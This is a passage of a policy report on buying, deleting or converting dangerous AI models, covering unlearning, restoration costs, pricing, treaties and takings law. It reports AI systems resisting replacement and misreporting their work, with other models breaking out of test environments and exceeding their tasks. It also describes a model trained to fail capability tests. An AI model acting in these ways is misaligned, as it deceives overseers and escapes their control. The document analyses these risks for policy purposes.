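The remaining experiments don't give a restoration cost. O'Brien and colleagues stopped retraining at 305 million tokens, which is 0.055 percent of the 550 billion in the original training. This took about 17 hours on two chips, and they say it isn't a large amount of training. Restoration through the kind of retraining they tried would take more, but nobody knows how much more. For Heron, 0.055 percent would be $110,000, a small expense for a company.

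Roland and colleagues tested their models with only half a million tokens. If their largest model had as much training text per weight as their 800-million-weight model, it was trained on about 100 billion tokens, and the test used about 0.0005 percent of that amount. Lee and colleagues compared how quickly different models relearned. Their comparison shows which method is better, but not how much training full recovery would take.

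For an outsider, good training texts may cost more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But a developer that has filtered its data already has this material in the texts the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the texts they removed. As with uranium, the protection is therefore better against an amateur than against the seller.

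### Why small models may mislead

The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

Some of the trends with model size are encouraging. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and that cutting out modules kept pace with filtering. However, they ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and one result at the largest size was inconsistent with the rest. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering removed more from larger models.

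But larger models also learn faster. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, the retraining needed to restore a capability became a smaller share of their original training. The share fell for every removal method, and it fell fastest for RMU. Restoration cost is measured as a share of the original training cost, so the 5 percent found for a model with 254 million weights is probably too high for a frontier model. Both trends can hold because a larger filtered model is further behind an unfiltered model of the same size but also catches up faster.

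Filtering errors may also matter more for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research finding that the number of deliberately planted texts needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If dangerous texts work the same way, a filter that misses one in a thousand might be good enough for a small model but useless for a large one trained on far more text.

Another limitation is that small models aren't capable enough to be dangerous, so researchers have to remove a stand-in for a dangerous capability and measure how well the model predicts text about it. Most of these experiments also omit the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether those stages would strengthen or erode the separation they achieved.

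### Converting a model or replacing it

Only unlearning really converts an existing model, and it is the easiest method to reverse. The damage-and-repair method also starts from the existing weights, but at its strongest setting it costs 60 to 80 percent as much as training again. For Heron, that would be $120 million to $160 million if the result carried over. Filtering and reserved weights require a new training run, so they would give the company a safer replacement for Heron rather than make Heron itself safe.

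The original model is therefore still on the company's servers, as dangerous as before, and the buyer again has to prove that every copy of the old weights is gone. The contract would also have to cover the texts that the filter removed or, with removable modules, the modules themselves. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had 49.2 million weights, which would fit in about 100 megabytes at two bytes each. A company that kept this file could restore the capability by putting the module back.

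Conversion also costs more than it seemed to if it means replacing the model. The holder would give up little, but a company that has to train Heron again will want to be paid for the training. Adding a filter to a run the company was already planning would cost far less, so the cheapest time to pay for a safe model is before the company trains it.

### Testing for a capability that should be gone

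Suppose the company delivers a converted Heron and the government asks Heron to break into a test system. If Heron succeeds, the government knows that the conversion failed, but if it doesn't, the government knows much less, because a better-designed attempt might have worked. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

More attempts help only a little. If Heron fails 300 times in a row, the government can be 95 percent confident that Heron's success rate is below 1 percent, since a model with a 1 percent success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time. But a criminal could let it try 10,000 times, and at a success rate of 0.5 percent it would get in about 50 times. The calculation also covers only attempts like those in the test, not attempts by a user who gives the model better instructions or tools.

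Written tests also have flaws. Someone who knows no biology can get 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three AI models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. The remaining questions still test what a model knows, not what it can help someone do.

A model may also be able to use dangerous facts it never learned, if it is given them when it answers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, although the filter had kept such facts out of their training data. A converted model with access to a search engine could look up much of what it had lost. O'Brien and colleagues note that its user could search for the same facts directly, so the model might add little. But it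 could add more if the hard part is putting the facts together.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a model's answers can be misleading about whether a capability has been removed. They trained a model that had learned Korean to copy one that had never been trained on Korean, until the two made almost identical predictions on both English and Korean text. Yet when they then trained both models on Korean, the first model learned it much faster.

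A buyer therefore has to test a conversion by trying to reverse it. If its experts restore the skill for $3 million, restoring it costs at most that much, and someone more skilled might do it for less. If they give up after spending $3 million, the cost is probably higher, though a method they didn't try might work for less. For this test, the government needs access to the weights and a supply of the dangerous texts, which the company may not want to hand over.

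The seller also has a reason to cheat, because it gains if Heron looks dangerous before the sale and harmless afterwards. It could hand over a different model for testing, or train Heron to fail the tests it expects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests guarding against the first trick by running the test on protected hardware that checks whether the weights match those the company uses. The hardware can't detect the second trick, because a model trained to fail really does fail. The same report warns that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so governments may be unable to verify many important properties even if the hardware works.

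### Where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

All four methods require someone to decide what the model should lose and what it should keep. This was fairly easy in the experiments, because Korean is a different language from English and Wikipedia labels its articles by topic.

Even so, the filters removed useful material. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the biology classifier in "Deep Ignorance" catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous. In their own experiment, the strict filter made the model worse at medicine and chemistry because it cut those subjects from the training data to remove the biology in them. A drug company might not want a model that is weak in those subjects.

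Filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can keep out, while a tendency such as writing abusive text doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering should work better for removing instructions for making a pathogen than for removing skill at manipulation.

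Heron's skill is probably one of the hard cases, because a programmer who can find a security hole to repair it can also use it to break in. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity capability, but their cybersecurity texts were research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted them. Lee and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Neither experiment tested whether a model could still write good software after losing the ability to attack it. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap heavily.

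Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a much larger example, though not a controlled experiment. Leaving cybersecurity data out of its training lowered its score on a cyber test only modestly. K3, the model it came from, may have already learned the subject. Another possible reason is that learning ordinary programming gives a model most of the skills an attacker needs. If the second reason is the main one, removing Heron's ability to break into computer systems would also remove much of the programming help that customers pay for, and the company would want to be paid nearly as much to convert the model as to destroy it.

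## How AI developers retire models, and what a purchase would cost

The price a company would charge to destroy a model depends partly on what it would otherwise have done with the model. When developers announce that they are "retiring" a model, they usually mean only that they have taken it off the market and kept the weights.

### What happens to old models

Developers withdraw old models because serving them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing a model's files is cheap by comparison, so deleting a withdrawn model saves the company almost nothing more.

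A company may also want a retired model back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, but so many users protested that it quickly brought the model back, as Häggström recounts in *On model weight preservation*. It couldn't have done that if it had deleted the weights. OpenAI also keeps older models available for programmers to use in their own software. A reader commenting on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* mentioned in passing that there were around 100, but this is not an official count.

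In November 2025, Anthropic turned the habit of keeping weights into a promise. It will preserve every model it has released to the public, and every model that its staff use significantly from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users are attached to particular models.
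- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

A buyer could compensate the company for losing customers and pay researchers to study the model before it is destroyed. Money does less to address the other concerns. Paying Anthropic wouldn't compensate the model, if there is anything to compensate. And if models behave worse when they expect to be replaced, regularly selling them for destruction could worsen that behavior.

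Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company then made an exception to its usual shutdown because Opus 3 was so popular, but hasn't promised the same for later models.

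Häggström finds much of the case for preservation convincing, but not the part about models that resist replacement. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have built that AI. He also raises an objection that Anthropic's announcement doesn't address. Suppose the company discovers after release that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. A thief could steal the stored weights, or the model could copy itself to another computer. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, so Anthropic would have to break its promise. Häggström thinks this scenario is plausible enough that the company shouldn't have made the promise.

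In the prospectus it published for investors before selling shares in November 2026, Anthropic admits that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

One of Häggström's readers suggested a compromise in which researchers study the dangerous model in a guarded facility with no network connection, then delete it on a fixed date. That would preserve the evidence for a while, but someone would have to protect the model from theft until it was deleted.

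Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models makes it less willing to accept payment for destroying one, because it would have to break its word publicly. An outsider could use a fingerprint of the weights to check whether Anthropic is keeping the promise. The promise doesn't cover a model that Anthropic never released and hardly used.

Most models that developers withdraw aren't worth buying. If open models catch up in about four months, as Mozilla estimates, then by the time a company withdraws a two-year-old model, anyone can download an open one that is as capable.

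### The model that OpenAI held back

New models that a developer considers unsafe are a more serious target. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back.

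OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that falls short of that bar can still be useful inside the company. On 17 November, less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The short gap suggests that OpenAI kept the underlying model and trained it further instead of starting again.

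If a government had paid OpenAI in September to keep GPT-6.1 off the market, it would have paid for something OpenAI did for free. Paying OpenAI to delete the weights would have been much more likely to change what it did, since it seems to have had no plan to delete them. But that would have cost much more, because OpenAI would have lost its head start on GPT-6.2.

Developers have also paused training without being paid to. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own security incidents, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

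In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company used AI agents to attack its own training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service they tried, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and plans to do so until it has adequate safeguards.

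These pauses show that developers will give up some time without payment when their own systems are visibly failing. They show much less about what payment a developer would accept to give up a model, because each pause was short and the company kept everything it had before.

A government can also suspend a model without paying, though this doesn't destroy the model's weights. According to the commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June 2026.

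### What developers say would make them stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company is therefore most likely to pause for free when it is well ahead. Unfortunately, a purchase would also gain the most time then, because rivals would need longer to catch up.

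In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Investors had just valued the company at $965 billion (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), the proposal required an enforceable agreement among developers around the world. Anthropic's reason, according to an analysis from Fudan University, was that a company pausing alone would fall behind its rivals without making the world much safer.

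By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on safety can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. His plan has three steps:

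1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take the first step alone. Amodei warns that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

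Amodei's position was not much simpler by November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. One of them, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (Anews, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares started trading that month, Amodei also promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. The pledge doesn't mention rivals, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when it is confident.

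A payment can address only some of these concerns. It can replace the income a company loses by stopping, but it can't restore the company's lead. The company could spend the money on chips and try to catch up later. If Amodei's worry is that China will get ahead, paying an American company to stop makes that more likely.

A payment to one developer may speed up its rivals. If a company gives up a model that would have earned $4 billion, and customers spend half of that on competing models instead, the competitors have an extra $2 billion to put towards their next models. An agreement in which each developer stops only if the others do would address this problem more directly than a payment.

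However, developers have a reason to emphasise their rivals, because a company that says it would stop if everyone else did can appear responsible while it carries on. Nobody has made these companies a serious offer, so their statements don't show that they would refuse one. Their actions are at least consistent with what they say about competition. OpenAI resumed training within two weeks and released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares started trading.

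### How long a purchase would last

A well-funded rival can replace a model as soon as it has built one as good. Mozilla's four-month average is a reasonable starting point for open models, but the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Some publishers, such as Moonshot, try to suppress such skills, while others don't.

The delay may also depend on which model the government buys. If followers keep up by training on the leading model's answers, as the White House says Moonshot did with Fable, destroying the leading model before its release would slow them too. Other developers of closed models may need no time to catch up. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

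The four months start when the model comes out, not when the government pays. If officials discover the danger after two months and spend another month negotiating, only one month is left when they pay. Häggström points out that people have kept discovering new abilities in models for several months after release. By the time a government learns that a model has a dangerous ability, open models may already have it too.

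Poorer developers have to wait until training gets cheaper. If costs follow the computing power needed, the wait is:

years until affordable = log(cost today ÷ developer's budget) ÷ log(factor by which costs fall each year)

Barnett's range for that factor is 3 to 60. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today:

| Developer's budget | Wait if costs fall 3-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 60-fold a year |
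| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | 7.6 months | 2 months |
| $50 million | 33 months | 9 months |

A purchase could therefore keep a capability away from a small group for nine months to almost three years, provided that nobody publishes an equivalent model in that time. Open models are only months behind, so somebody may well do so.

### A price for four months

Suppose a new model called Osprey cost $1 billion to train and will earn $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Other developers will match it after four months. To keep the calculation simple, assume that Osprey brings its owner no extra income after that. If the owner destroys it on the day of its launch, the least it should accept is:

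minimum price = income lost per month × months until others match the model = $1 billion × 4 = $4 billion

The government pays $1 billion for each month without Osprey, which is worth it if Osprey would do more than $1 billion of harm a month. If the government picks a model that others will match after one month, it pays only $1 billion but gets only one month without that capability. A low price can therefore mean that the purchase won't achieve much.

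The owner could lose less than $4 billion. If half of the customers switched to its previous model, it would lose $2 billion. It might also save the cost of running Osprey. But according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its income depends on customer usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A company in that position would save little at first.

The threat of lawsuits would reduce the price further. Suppose the owner sees a 1 percent chance of owing $100 billion in damages for a disaster caused by Osprey. Giving up the model would save it $1 billion in expected damages, so it should accept $3 billion. Insurance would weaken this effect, but Anthropic doubts that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The owner could also go bankrupt before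 paying the full $100 billion, and the part it expects never to pay wouldn't lower its price.

The loss could also be larger than $4 billion, because customers don't all leave on the day a rival catches up. If Osprey would have kept earning half its income for another year, and the owner has nothing else to sell those customers, the owner would lose another $6 billion. The government would then have to pay $10 billion for the same four months.

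If the company has withheld Osprey from sale, the price depends on what it plans to do with the model. If it has given up on Osprey, it should accept a price near zero, and the government would be paying to remove the risk that someone steals the weights or that the model causes trouble inside the company. If it wants to repair Osprey and sell it, as OpenAI seems to have done with its shelved model, it should ask for at least $3 billion. Without the old weights, it would have to spend $1 billion on training again and would lose two months of its four-month lead, and those two months are worth $2 billion.

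The price is much higher if the owner thinks a short lead could become a permanent one. Nolan reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. A company might therefore expect Osprey to help it build the next model before its rivals do. If the owner believes Osprey adds 10 percentage points to its chance of a lasting advantage worth $500 billion, the price rises by 0.1 × $500 billion = $50 billion.

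| Osprey's situation | Minimum price | What the government gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On sale, with no income after others match it | $4 billion | Four months without the model |
| On sale, with half its income continuing for another year | $10 billion | Four months without the model |
| Withheld and abandoned | Almost nothing | Less risk of theft or internal accidents |
| Withheld, but due for repair and sale | $3 billion | The same, and a two-month delay to the repaired version |
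| On sale, and might bring a lasting advantage | $54 billion | Four months without the model |

In the last case, the government pays $13.5 billion a month. Even if it thinks the owner is far too optimistic about its lasting advantage, it has to pay a price based on the owner's opinion.

### What real companies earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anews reported about $17 billion for the third quarter. Replacing four months of revenue from all its models would have cost about $11 billion at the first-half rate and about $23 billion at the third-quarter rate, which is more than Russia earned in two decades from the uranium of some 20,000 warheads. Because revenue is growing so fast, a price that looks fair when negotiations start could be far too low by the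 time they end.

A price based on profit would be much lower. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, a rough measure of profitability, was $1.6 billion in the first half of the year, or about $1.1 billion for every four months. That would be a fair price only if Anthropic's costs stopped along with its sales, and many wouldn't. It has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, which is about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. It could rent out some of the computing power it no longer needed, but probably at a loss if it had to do so quickly.

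OpenAI's figures are less certain because it hasn't published a prospectus. Unnamed sources told Reuters in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is about $4.2 billion a month. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

A government that wanted a company to leave the business for good would have to pay close to the company's whole market value. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion if employees' options and similar claims count as shares. In early October, prospective investors had thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion, but after technology shares fell on 5 November, many were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. The price could therefore have fallen by more than $700 billion in about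 five weeks, even though the models had not become less dangerous.

Even a much smaller deal could cost shareholders a lot. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the value of AI companies depends on the continued spread of the technology. If investors took the sale of one model as a sign of more to come, and Anthropic's market value fell by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $13 billion, which an offer of $4 billion wouldn't cover.

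Anthropic also isn't as short of cash as Russia was in 1993. It raised more than $107 billion from its share sale and a private placement, and $4 billion would increase that by less than 4 percent. Its seven founders are each worth more than $20 billion and have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares in the company to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A personal payment therefore probably wouldn't persuade them. But the company needs far more than $107 billion to meet its commitments, and a slump in AI investment could make it much more willing to sell.

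Anthropic might still distrust the most likely buyer, the US government. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that one court largely sided with Anthropic in August and another upheld the designation in September. With that dispute still in court, Anthropic might want full payment before deleting anything, while the government would want to see the deletion before paying.

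## Proposals for AI and the design of a purchase scheme

One of the most detailed plans for halting AI development includes payment for chips but not for deleting models. The plan is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at everything) until someone knows how to do it safely.

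### What the draft treaty would pay for

The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban training runs above 10^24 operations (single additions or multiplications), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Inspectors would have to approve any smaller run above 10^22 operations. Within 120 days, each country would also have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

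The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues think nobody could stop people from running the ones with published weights. The draft does ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an old model further.

That limit wouldn't protect a conversion, because a company could try to restore a removed capability without inspectors' approval. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the retraining that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 1.3 × 10^19 operations. That is almost 800 times below the level at which inspectors would have to approve it. Retraining a model the size of Kimi K3 on the same number of tokens would take at most about 5 × 10^21 operations, still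 only half that level.

Scher and colleagues, like Barnett in his later paper, want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, but it may already be late for that. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable in 2026 over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards.

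The draft discusses payments in an appendix on finding chips. A government could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in a monitored building in return for something like cheap electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them in secret. Scher and colleagues expect these offers to help most with groups of roughly 16 to 100 H100s, which are hard to find by other means. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, which could stay in place under the same owners once they have monitoring equipment.

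### Access in return for restraint

Member countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure, and would generally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but could still use nuclear power. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a researcher from the institute describes nuclear power as a sort of compensation.

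*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would give middle-sized powers a share of the world's computing power in return for joining, as Astral Codex Ten explains. It would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no single company or country gets too far ahead. That rule would work against a purchase scheme, because anyone with enough chips could use the published methods to replace a model the government had paid to destroy.

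Offers of access have a mixed record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two nuclear power stations. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later. The United States and its partners never finished the power stations, so they at least withheld the most valuable part of the payment. But North Korea had kept its old reactor and could restart it when the deal ended.

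### Buying companies out, banning them or fining them

*systematically dismantle the ai compute*, a blog post, suggests that governments buy out the companies that make advanced AI chips. They could also buy back chips that nobody has accounted for, perhaps at a large mark-up. The mark-up would need a cut-off date. Otherwise, if an unregistered $30,000 chip fetches $45,000, traders will buy new chips and leave them unregistered.

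Others have asked whether $1 trillion could buy and close most of the West's advanced AI projects, with contracts that bar their researchers from similar work. Anthropic alone was worth more than that after its first day of trading.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, caution governments against negotiating with AI companies at all. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a plan is worthless if one chief executive can defeat it by refusing. They add that a chief executive who tried to close his company might lose his job, and that if the company did close, another would take its place. They also doubt that the companies' leaders would keep a deal.

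With a ban, the government wouldn't need anyone to agree on a price, but it would still have to find every copy. A ban might make copies harder to find. If Heron's company discovers that the model can break into systems, and the government destroys such models without paying, the company has a reason to hide the discovery, while a payment would give it a reason to report it. A national ban also wouldn't apply in other countries, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a global one.

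A third approach is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that no AI company could pay for a large enough disaster. Covid-19, for comparison, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman proposes that the other leading developers pay whatever the company at fault can't, with the riskier ones paying more. This would give developers a reason to watch each other.

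Making AI companies liable for damage that a rival can't pay for might even turn them into buyers of dangerous systems. Suppose an AI system called Osprey has a 1 percent chance of causing $600 billion of damage, and its owner could pay only $100 billion. Its rivals would owe the other $500 billion, an expected cost of $5 billion. The owner should accept $3 billion to destroy Osprey, so the rivals would gain by paying it, and the government wouldn't have to spend anything. But each rival would prefer the others to pay. The rivals would also gain Osprey's customers, so competition authorities would have good reason to be suspicious. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law, but an exemption would have to be very broad to cover this purchase.

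The website Extinction Bounties proposes huge fines for developing prohibited AI, with the whole fine going to whoever exposes the violation first. Developers would have to insure against the fines, and their insurers would audit them to avoid paying. The fines are supposed to match the potential harm, but no insurer could pay a fine of many trillions of dollars, so Friedman's problem applies to insurers too. The reward for exposing violations is more promising, and a purchase contract could include one.

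### Whether an order would require compensation

If a company refuses to sell, a government might order it to destroy the model. In the United States, the government might still have to pay the company, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when private property is taken for public use. Scher and colleagues mention this clause as a possible way to move chips into monitored sites. How it would apply to deleting a model is unsettled, and older cases support conflicting answers.

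Courts have often refused compensation when the government was preventing harm. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer got nothing when the state banned alcohol. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying for the cedars. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected claims from owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, after a new rule told them to destroy or surrender them. It reasoned that federal law had already banned machine guns and let officials decide what counted as one. (The Supreme Court later struck down the rule for other reasons.)

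*United States v. Caltex* (1952) may be the closest case. In 1941 the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay for them. A government that destroys Heron's weights to keep them from a foreign spy agency could make a similar argument, though it would be weaker in peacetime.

Other cases help the owner. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) established that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case raisins. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and secret model weights might well qualify. But the Court also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted under rules that already allowed the government to use that data. If Congress announced now that officials may order dangerous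 models destroyed, developers would probably have a weaker claim to compensation for models they train later.

The government is less likely to have to pay for a temporary shutdown than for an order to destroy a model. In 2002 the Supreme Court decided that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An emergency shutdown power like the one in the FRONTIER Act might therefore cost the government less, but the model's weights would survive.

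The law affects the price even if nobody goes to court. Suppose Osprey's owner would lose $4 billion by giving up the model. The owner sees a 50 percent chance that the government will order the model's destruction if it refuses to sell, and a 30 percent chance that a court would then award it the full $4 billion. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 = $2.6 billion on average, so the owner should accept anything above that. If the law clearly guaranteed full compensation, the threat of a destruction order wouldn't lower the price.

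### What the government could buy

A government could buy something easier to check instead of the model's weights, but the seller may then still be able to use the model.

| Purchase | How well the buyer can check it | What the seller could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion of the weights | Poorly, because of hidden copies | Run a hidden copy |
| Destruction of an encryption key | Well, if the setup began before training | Use any readable copy that escaped |
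| Chips | Well, by counting them | Run the model on other chips |
| Staff time | Fairly well, by checking where people work | Hire other people |
| A swap of the weights for access to a safer model | Poorly for the weights, well for the access | Use the safer model and a hidden copy |

Chips are the easiest to count, partly because so few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors can therefore compare a few companies' sales records with what they find in data centres. Chips also use a lot of electricity (100,000 H100s need 70 megawatts, at 700 watts each), and satellite images can show the power lines. Even so, Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s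 into China.

The problem is that running an existing model takes few chips. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s hinders large training runs, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. But the 12 to 16 H200s that Raymond recommends for Kimi K3 could all stay outside the monitored sites, because an H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed. The seller could also buy new chips, unless governments limit production, as the draft would let the United States and China do.

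A government that wants to buy keys has to start before training. It could pay a developer to train inside sealed hardware and have a neutral custodian hold one of the key's two parts. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the government would pay an agreed price and the custodian would destroy its part. The government shouldn't hold that part itself, because it could then destroy the model without paying. If the hardware adds $50 million to the cost of each model, and one model in 20 turns out to be dangerous, the government would spend $1 billion on hardware for every model it needs to retire, in addition to the agreed price. In return, it would get much better evidence of deletion.

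As a related safeguard, Plan A includes software on the chips that would let either the United States or China halt them. This could stop a model without destroying it.

Paying staff to do other work has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which dates from 1994 and found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Paying 300 of them $5 million a year would cost $1.5 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's average weekly revenue in the third quarter. But many Soviet scientists had lost their funding, whereas AI companies compete for researchers and could train new ones, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

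In a swap, the holder gives up its weights and gets supervised access to a safer model on someone else's computers. This costs the buyer little, and the buyer can cut off access if the holder cheats. A swap suits a small company or a medium-sized country better than a leading developer, which already has a model as good as the one offered. The holder also has to trust that the buyer won't cut it off for political reasons, and Anthropic might not trust this after its dispute with the US government.

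### One contract, term by term

For a company like Heron's, the most direct contract still covers the weights, with other terms added because deletion is hard to verify. Each term addresses a failure seen in the earlier models or cases.

| Term | What Heron's contract would say | What it is meant to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | One fund for all the participating governments, with part of the money from a levy on AI developers | Governments bid against each other, or each waits for another to pay |
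| What qualifies | A dangerous skill that outside testers have confirmed, that few others have and that nobody has published | The fund pays for something anyone can download |
| Cut-off date | An outside body must already have had the model's fingerprint when the scheme was announced, and the offer closes after a year | Companies train or keep models in order to sell them |
| Baseline declaration | The company lists every copy, checkpoint and derived model | The company deletes one version and claims it forgot the others |
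| Price rule | The fund replaces lost ordinary income, and the offer falls every month | Companies make models more dangerous or hold out for more |
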